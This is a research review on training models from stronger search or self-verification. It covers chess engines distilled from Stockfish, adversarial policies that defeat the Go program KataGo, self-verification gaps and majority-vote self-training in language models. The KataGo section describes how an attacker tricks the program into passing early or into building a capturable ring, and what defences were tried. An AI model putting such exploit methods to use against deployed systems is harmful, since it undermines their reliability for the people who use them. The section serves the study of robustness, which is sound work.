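The player in the middle column runs the value output on the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result, which amounts to a search one move deep. That search alone recovers about 30% of the gap for AlphaZero and 22% for Leela.

The main experiment tested how well a network could imitate another program's search. The teacher was Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which combines a conventional search with a small, fast network for evaluating positions. Ruoss and colleagues collected mostly distinct positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single machine more than 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the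 evaluations, and it played the move with the highest prediction.

In the tournament against other programs, the student's rating was 2,299 and its teacher's was 2,711, so the student's expected score against its teacher was about 9%. The student solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. In fast games against people on Lichess, the student's rating was 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that its rating was lower against programs because they punish its occasional tactical slips more severely and do not resign when they are losing. Ratings from the two pools of opponents may also not be comparable.

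Some of the student's problems came from its labels. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the researchers recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. The labels therefore didn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and in won positions the student could switch between plans without finishing the game. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the student's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, so play still involved some search.

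The kind of label mattered as well. A smaller version of the student solved 83% of puzzles when it learned the evaluations of all moves, and 66% when it learned only Stockfish's top move. Much of that difference comes from the number of labels, since a typical position has about thirty legal moves to evaluate and only one top move. Anthony, Tian and Barber had found a similar advantage for visit counts in Hex.

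This was a single round of imitation, and the student was never used in a new search, so the experiment shows how much of one search a network can learn but not how far repeated rounds could go. Labels from self-play have since produced a slightly stronger student. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network of 243 million parameters on 500 million games in which a network of roughly 100 million parameters searched 600 positions per move. Their student reached 2,347 on the same scale by playing its most probable move, using a thirtieth of the computation per move that the student of Stockfish needed. They attribute much of the result to a design that represents how squares relate to one another on a chessboard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher.

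More recently, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) described BT4, a Leela network, as playing at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. Its own match against a person was a modest test, five wins in five games against a player rated a little over 2,100. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings on a computer chess list in April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. (That list uses another scale again, so one cannot subtract the student's rating from them.)

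In a few positions, a single pass through a network gives a better evaluation than an enormous search. A fortress in chess is a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break into. Monroe and Chalmers show one from a computer tournament game that ended in a draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions, evaluated the game as overwhelmingly won, and stayed near that evaluation for more than 100 moves. Their network gave a 76% chance of a draw and assigned 93% probability to the only move that held the fortress.

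The example was chosen to show off the network, and the paper does not test where the network's judgement came from. Game results are a likely source. A search that looks thirty moves ahead in a fortress finds a large material advantage and no end to the game, but a completed game labels every earlier position a draw. A student can therefore get information from the rules that its teacher's search would miss.

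### The opponent that self-play never produced

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as its results improved. It learned only from its own side of the games, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

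The first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. This ended the game with the adversary ahead under the computer rules of Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a second adversary. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

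These are the second adversary's results as KataGo, without the passing rule, searched more:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, with so few games, but the fall from 97% is too large for that. So search does help, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, which is longer than anyone would spend in an ordinary game.

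The adversary is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings are not meaningful when results form a cycle like this, and KataGo's rating did not reveal the weakness. People can also use the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start.

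Millions of games of self-play did not expose this weakness, even though in theory, idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The attack took some effort to find, but the adversary needed only 14% of the compute that went into KataGo.

KataGo's search labels can repeat the network's mistakes because the search relies on the network's values. Until the search looks far enough ahead to see the ring captured, the network misjudges every position in the tree in the same way, so more visits don't remove the error. The next network then learns the error from the visit proportions. A player who loses the ring loses the game whatever the network's value was, so game results should correct the error, but only if self-play includes such games. Both sides use the same network in self-play, so the side that could capture the ring also evaluates it as safe, and its search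 doesn't favour spending many moves preparing the capture. The search misses the capture for the same reason it missed move C, but the capture takes a long sequence of moves. Noise at the root may add one odd move to the search, but it will hardly ever add the whole sequence.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also suspect self-play. They argue that a program may explore less when its only opponent has the same strength and judges positions the same way. KataGo's developer had instead proposed that the cause was its convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, and that test might fail on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of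 the board directly. It reached the level of top human players with a long search but still lost 78% of its games to an adversary. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of the time. The convolutional design is therefore unlikely to be the cause, which leaves self-play as the main candidate, though Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

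### Teaching the missing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Once the developers had supplied these positions, the usual search and rules could label them well enough to teach the network a defence.

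The repair did not last. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues followed KataGo's later versions, which had seen more of these positions. They also tried a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and the adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary. These are the results of adversaries trained against each finished defence:

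| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so they do not form a trend. An adversary trained against the December 2023 version also found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits per move, and less well when KataGo searched more.

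After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly every version of the attack it had trained against. The new attacks differed from the old ones in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A human player hardly notices such differences and can defend against all the attacks in much the same way, but what KataGo had learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

Some evidence suggests that defences could improve. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more compute per point of win rate against the retrained KataGo than against the original, so enough training of this kind might make attacks impractical. In the nine-round experiment, one new adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. KataGo's official training also devotes only a few tenths of a percent of its games to these positions, because it aims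 to keep the program strong in normal play.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might remove the vulnerability. Finding those attacks is the bottleneck, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. They also suggest replacing plain self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents, so that a program faces strategies its own network would never choose.

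## When is a language model's considered answer better than its first one?

A Go program's search may rely on mistaken values, but every game ends and the rules determine who won. A language model answering an exam question has no such check. It can write a hundred answers and pick the one it rates highest, but the same weights produce both the answers and the ratings, so the pick may be no better than its first answer, or worse. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each task, whether the model with extra compute (the teacher) outperforms the model without it (the student).

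### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, supplied the usual measure. A model $f$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f(y\mid x)$. A checker $g$, which can be the same model with a different prompt, gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$. A rule $w$ turns the scores into weights, and these produce a new set of probabilities:

$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)).$$

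The simplest rule gives weight 1 to answers that reach a threshold and 0 to the rest. If $J$ is the average quality of the answers, usually the share that are correct, the *generation-verification gap* is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w(\hat u_g)])-J(f),$$

or accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before.

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. A model asked for the arrival time gives four different answers, and then scores each of them out of 10 (the numbers are invented):

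| Answer | Probability | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 11:15 | 40% | 6 |
| 12:15 (correct) | 30% | 9 |
| 12:05 | 20% | 8 |
| 12:25 | 10% | 3 |

A threshold of 8 keeps 12:15 and 12:05, whose probabilities become 60% and 40% after rescaling. Accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, so the gap is 30 points. A majority vote among many samples would select 11:15. If the model had given 11:15 a 9 and 12:15 a 6, the filter would have removed the only correct answer, and the gap would have been −30 points.

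A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible there and averages over questions. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(\hat u_g)])-J_x(f)}{1-J_x(f)}\right],$$

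where $J_x$ is accuracy on question $x$. In the example it is 30 points out of a possible 70, or 43%.

The gap measures how much more accurate the teacher's filtered answers are than the student's answers before training. If training brings the student's accuracy to within $\varepsilon$ of the filtered answers' accuracy, the student improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. The gap is zero on any question that the model always answers the same way, because the filter has no alternatives to choose from.

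### How well could the models of 2024 check themselves?

Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used versions that had not yet gone through the fine-tuning that makes a chat assistant. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once. In one method it just rated how likely the word "Correct" was against "Incorrect". In another it justified its judgement in up to 50 words and then gave a score from 1 to 10. These are the results for the Qwen-1.5 models on the school maths problems of GSM8K, with written scores and a threshold of 8:

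| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Above the smallest model sizes, the gap barely changes, but larger models correct a growing share of their remaining errors. Song and colleagues conjecture that this share, the relative gap, rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The pattern depended on the method of checking, and it disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. Single-word verdicts were erratic. At one setting, they raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.4 points but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's by 5.6. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) later adopted written checks for this reason.

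These gains are small compared with the 26 points that Qwen3-14B gained from longer reasoning in Carlon and colleagues' experiment. In Song's study, though, the first answers already included written reasoning, so the only extra compute was repeated sampling and one short check per answer.

The researchers also had models check one another's answers. A stronger checker increased the gain from checking, while a stronger answerer reduced it, because the stronger answerer's mistakes were harder to spot. When a small model checked a large one, there was sometimes no gain.

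They then trained each of four Qwen-1.5 models on the answers it had approved, and repeated the whole process. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for the model with 7 billion parameters as for the one with 72 billion. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it took about four rounds. After the first round on GSM8K, the two smaller students were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on, but only because they had learned to write their answers in the format that the benchmark's marking program required.

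Single answers became more accurate over the rounds, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among many samples (*pass@k*, for $k$ samples) fell. The model had probably converged on wrong answers that it kept approving, since the decline did not occur when the researchers filtered with the true answers instead.

Results on two kinds of task were surprising. On the trivia questions in Natural Questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and checking improved this by at most 0.3 percentage points. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, checking raised the same model's score from 9% to 26%, but Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. Sudoku, at least on large grids, is a textbook case of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, but a model still has to be able to check it. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data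 included many examples of maths answers being checked and hardly any of Sudoku solutions being checked.

### Newer models and their own mistakes

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared a model's own labels with true ones. They used logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Google's Gemma 3 models wrote solutions and then judged each one several times, and the researchers discarded solutions on which the verdicts were too evenly split. The models then learned to prefer the solutions they had accepted over those they had rejected. In a second version, the model revised rejected solutions until it accepted them. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests had up to eight. These are the accuracies after one round:

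| Model | Before | Own verdicts | Own verdicts, with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model scored within a point of the result from true labels, so a model's own checking can work nearly as well as true labels. The "own verdicts" column slightly overstates the results, because it shows the best of four cut-offs for agreement, and finding the best one requires an answer key. The smallest model got worse at the other three cut-offs.

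Further rounds of training on its own labels raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%. When the researchers used true labels in the third round instead, the score reached 52.6%. The model could still learn a good deal at that point, and the quality of its own labels was limiting its improvement.

One reason is that models accept their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each one. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own. According to a survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model may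 also correct an error in a user's message but miss the identical error in its own earlier text.

A model that gets better at answering doesn't necessarily get better at checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models to check their own solutions also made them better at solving problems, but training them to solve problems did not improve their checking.

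### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Song and colleagues explained the trivia result by supposing that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a stage between the two. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one, and reject a wrong one.

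All eight models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. For part of training, judgement could be well above chance while recall was near zero. The gap usually closed with more passes, though it never closed for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so it did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

Further training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while judgement declined more slowly. In another experiment, the researchers changed the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, so a checker in that state would approve out-of-date labels.

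Davidson and colleagues found similar stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time, and rejected a slightly altered one 88% of the time.

These percentages are not directly comparable, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores. The study also did not test how much self-training would help. Suppose GPT 5.4 checked its own answers about these games at the same error rates. Out of 100 answers, it would keep 40 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, so 87% of the labels would be right. But if it always gets the same half of the games right and gives the same wrong scores for the others, filtering only removes questions, and the student is trained on no correct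 answer that it wouldn't have given anyway. Checking can teach the student a fact only if the model sometimes gets that fact right and sometimes gets it wrong.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's models showed no gap between recall and judgement on trivia because the facts appeared often enough in their training data for recall to become as good as judgement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. It may have learned some facts thoroughly and others not at all, and neither kind produces a gap.

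Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed recall in GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept statements, whether correct or false. The model accepted 90% of correct statements instead of 82%, but rejected only 61% of false ones instead of 64%. In the smaller GPT 5.4 Mini, the share of false statements rejected fell from 54% to 43%. For a checker, accepting more false statements outweighs the benefit of accepting more correct ones, because accepted errors go straight into the training data.

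Other studies do find that thinking helps recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines two explanations for the gain: the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored, and helps most where direct recall is weakest. These findings may be compatible with Davidson's, because Davidson compared low effort with medium effort and did not compare either with no thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models do not reason their best about factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to reason better about these questions.

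Davidson and colleagues cite work by Peter West and others on a "generative AI paradox", in which models seem better at producing outputs than at judging them. They regard these tasks as a different class from recalling facts, and leave open why the gap between judging and producing reverses.

### Sharpening, and what it needs

Anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes from this that the gap between producing and checking is the amount of search required. It adds that in creative work the check is only approximate, so selecting among candidates raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good result. Huang and colleagues worked out how the amount of search required depends on how often a good candidate turns up.

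They call it *sharpening* when a process moves a model towards the responses it rates most highly. In their theorems, the rating is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. A model may need training to give its own most probable response because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins a solution with "Add" 60% of the time and "Multiply" 40% of the time. After "Add", three continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 20%. After "Multiply", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that full response has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Add" and misses the most likely response.

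Ten random samples will include the 36% response about 99% of the time, and comparing the samples' probabilities identifies it. Fine-tuning the model on responses selected this way makes the 36% response more probable. Once its probability exceeds 50%, always choosing the most likely next word is certain to produce it.

The number of samples this takes depends on what Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient,

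$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable response to prompt $x$. For a single prompt, this is the average number of samples it takes for that response to appear, which is about 2.8 in the example. They prove that fine-tuning on the winners works for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts if one draws roughly $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\epsilon$ samples for each. This assumes that the network is able to represent the winners' distribution. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a total number of samples that grows in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$.

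A few hard prompts can make the coefficient very large. If the best response has a probability of one half on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is about 10,000. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid this problem, but the proof requires a model with a simple enough structure and a clear margin between the best response and the second best.

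Correctness does not appear in any of these theorems, so sharpening can just as well entrench a mistake. Training helps only if the responses the model rates highest are better than its usual ones and likely enough for sampling to find.

Huang and colleagues tested the first condition by drawing 50 responses per question and keeping the most probable. This method beat picking the most likely next word at each step on at least one task for every model, but it did worse on others. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did worse on school maths because short responses tend to be more probable, so the method favoured answers that skipped the working.

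Nearly every question had at least one correct answer among the 50. This is limited evidence that the second condition is easy to meet, because several of the tasks were true-or-false or multiple choice, where 50 guesses would almost always include the right answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to its accuracy before fine-tuning when it always chose the likeliest next word. These are favourable cases, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had already done well in the sampling test, and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

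Qi and colleagues' results on logic puzzles fit the theory. Self-training made the models' single answers more accurate but hardly changed the share of puzzles they could solve in 32 attempts, so the models mostly became more reliable on puzzles they could already solve.

### Testing the teacher first

Before using a model's considered answers as labels, a developer can check whether they are better than its first ones. The developer needs a sample of the tasks to be labelled, with known correct answers. The model answers them first with its ordinary compute and then with the extra compute, and the difference in accuracy measures how much better the considered answers are.

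The developer has to mark both sets of answers by the same rules, or a change of format can look like a gain in ability. The developer should also test the checker on the model's own mistakes, since it may catch other errors much more easily. The sample has to be large, because with 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 75%, chance alone can shift a measured accuracy by 2.7 points either way, more than most of the gaps in the GSM8K table above. Comparing both answers on the same questions reduces this noise. The considered answer's lead also shrinks as the student improves, so the developer has to measure it again after each round.

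A model's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on a related one. Gemma 3 4B gained about 10 points from a round of self-training on the logic puzzles. When Qi and colleagues trained it on its own verdicts about a broad set of reasoning questions, many without checkable answers, it gained 1.6 points on a sample of MATH and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. In Song and colleagues' study, checking raised Qwen-2 7B's accuracy by about 2 points on school maths and not at all on Sudoku, although the rules for checking a Sudoku grid are simple.

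## Can a model learn from its own majority votes?

Majority voting chooses among a model's answers without asking the model to judge them. It samples many answers to the same question and takes the most common one. Correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as a way to get better answers without changing the model. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 43.0% of the GSM8K school maths problems with one answer each and 69.2% with a vote among 40. Votes can be counted only when answers match exactly, which restricts the method to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out.

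The majority answer can also serve as a training label. Producing it requires only extra samples, but the most common answer may be wrong.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 25% of the time. On question B, these figures are reversed. Its other answers to both questions are scattered errors. Across the two questions, a single answer is right 32.5% of the time on average. A vote among a very large number of samples is always right on A and always wrong on B, so its accuracy is 50%.

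A student that copies the vote perfectly therefore gains 17.5 points and meets the matching bar. But its samples now all agree, so a second vote returns the same two labels and the student stays at 50%.

Drawing more samples doesn't help overall, because it raises accuracy on A as much as it lowers accuracy on B. With 64 samples, the majority vote is right about 93% of the time on A and 7% on B. With thousands of samples, these figures would reach 100% and 0%.

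Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error. For a question $x$, let $B(x)$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V_m(x)$ be the chance that a vote among $m$ samples picks something other than the most probable answer. If there are only two possible answers, the chance that the label is wrong is

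$$U_m(x)=B(x)+(1-2B(x))\,V_m(x).$$

When $B=0$, this is just $V_m$, the error that comes from drawing too few samples. When $B=1$, it is $1-V_m$, so the label is right only when the sample happens to misrepresent the model. If a single answer is right with probability $\rho$, then

$$V_m(x)\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

For $\rho=0.6$, the bound on the chance of a wrong label is 28% with 64 samples and 0.6% with 256. (The true chance with 64 is about 5%.) For $\rho=0.4$, the same bounds apply to the chance of a correct label. As $m$ grows, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, which Wang, Wang and colleagues call population-majority bias. With more than two possible answers the formula is no longer exact, but more samples still remove only the errors that arise when the vote differs from the model's most likely answer.

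The size of the majority shows how stable a label is, but even a large majority can be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that in general nobody can detect such errors without outside information. Their training method therefore addresses only sampling error, making more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

The 50% ceiling depends on the student learning each question separately. Suppose instead that practice on A teaches it a step that B also needs, raising the share of right answers on B from 25% to 35% and lowering the share of the most common wrong answer from 40% to 30%. The next vote on B gives the right label, and the student can then become more accurate than the original vote. But training on B's wrong label can also make the student's answers on A worse.

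### The first large test

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM write 32 worked solutions to each training question, found the most common final answer, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it, without using an answer key. They then tested it on separate questions from six benchmarks. GSM8K and DROP involve arithmetic, ARC-c and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice science questions, and the two ANLI sets require the model to judge whether one statement follows from another.

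| Benchmark | One answer, before | Vote, before | One answer, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-c | 85.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

The paper's headline result for GSM8K, a rise from 74.4% to 82.1%, compares majority votes before and after training. The second and third columns of figures show how the student did against its teacher, the original model's majority vote. The student's single answers came close to that vote on three benchmarks and beat it on the other three. The lead on ANLI-A2 is too small to mean much, but the leads of 3.0 points on OpenBookQA and 3.9 points on ANLI-A3 are harder to dismiss.

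Part of the reason may be that wrong labels carried less weight in training than right ones. A question on which 30 of the 32 solutions agreed supplied 30 training examples, while a question on which 10 agreed supplied 10. On GSM8K, Huang, Gu and colleagues found that wrong majorities usually had less support, so they made up a smaller share of the training data than of the questions. The test questions were also new, so the student had not been trained on majority answers to them.

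Training on written reasoning as well as final answers raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K to 73.5%, compared with 61.6% when the researchers trained it on final answers alone. Training on both also raised its accuracy when it answered without written reasoning, from 17.9% to 32.2%, but this was still far below the original model's accuracy with reasoning. The model also improved on benchmarks whose questions it had not trained on, such as StrategyQA, where its accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.8%.

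The researchers trained the model for only one round. The majority vote was better after training than before, so a second round would have started from better labels.

### Voting on the test itself

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards based on its own majority vote. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the label. The algorithm then takes 32 of the 64 answers and rewards each with 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. The model votes at every training step, so when a question comes up again, the updated model votes on it again. They trained on the benchmark's own questions, without the answer key.

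These are accuracies for single answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school maths competitions, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
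| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

GPQA improved least. With four options to choose from, wrong answers can't scatter much, and the smallest model began at the level of guessing.

On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote among 16 samples before training. The vote also became more accurate during training, so the model was learning from a target that improved. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method surpasses the traditional limit of self-training.

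However, that limit may have been low. In the table above, the same model's single-answer accuracy on AMC rose by 20.3 points. If the two measurements are comparable, its initial vote was barely more accurate than a single answer, which is unusual. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's first labels were right for 37% of the problems, or about 11 of 30, and after training its single answers were right for about 12 on average. In a separate evaluation with 64 samples per question, the trained model did considerably better than the initial vote on every benchmark, so the size of its lead seems to depend on how one measures the vote.

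### Right rewards from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues explain that the model could learn from labels that were wrong on 63% of the AIME problems because 92% of the rewards were still correct, meaning that they matched the rewards the true answer would have produced. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total on average. When the label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

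A model might answer a question ten times, giving 3 twice, the correct answer 7 once, and a different wrong answer each of the other seven times. Because 3 is the most common answer, both 3s get a reward of 1 and the rest, including the correct 7, get 0. Seven of the ten rewards are right, since the other seven wrong answers should get 0, but training reinforces only the wrong answer 3.

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of these experiments, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average here is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each 3 therefore scores

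$$\frac{1-0.2}{0.4}=+2,$$

and every other answer, including the correct 7, scores −0.5. With the true label, the 7 would have scored +3.

When most answers are wrong, almost any reward that is mostly zeros will be accurate. In this example, giving every answer a reward of 0 would be 90% accurate and would teach the model nothing. On AIME, where single answers were right 12.9% of the time, the same reward would be about 87% accurate, so 92% is only a small improvement.

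Scattered errors limit the damage because few wrong answers get rewarded, but GRPO's scaling undoes much of this. Two matching answers out of ten receive a total of +4, and five out of ten receive +5, so GRPO reinforces a narrow winner almost as strongly as a clear one. In Huang, Gu and colleagues' method, the ratio would have been two to five. The improvement on AIME must therefore come from the problems with correct labels, from what the student learned on them that also applied to other problems, or from something other than the labels.

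### What else could have raised the scores?

Large gains in maths do not require practice on the test questions. The students may have memorised answers to the AIME set, which has only 30 problems and was used for 80 episodes of training, but a model that Zuo and colleagues trained on one benchmark also improved on all the others. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used vote rewards on a separate set of training problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 40.8% to 69.4%, nearly the 71.0% it reached when trained with true answers.

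Another possibility is that the starting scores understated what the models could do. MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 22.3% on the hardest, so difficulty was not its main problem. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and many were probably cut off. After training on that level alone, it scored 71.2%, with answers averaging 624 tokens. Training on majority votes can teach a model to finish its answers, because a response that is cut off before the final answer can't match the label.

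The fine-tuned version of the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, supports this reading. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured it at 73.2% on MATH-500 before any voting, almost exactly the base model's score after TTRL. TTRL then raised it only to 77.9%. Most of the base model's 40-point gain therefore brought it to a level that ordinary fine-tuning had already reached. The gain is still useful because the vote needed no answer key, but TTRL recovered ability more than it extended it.

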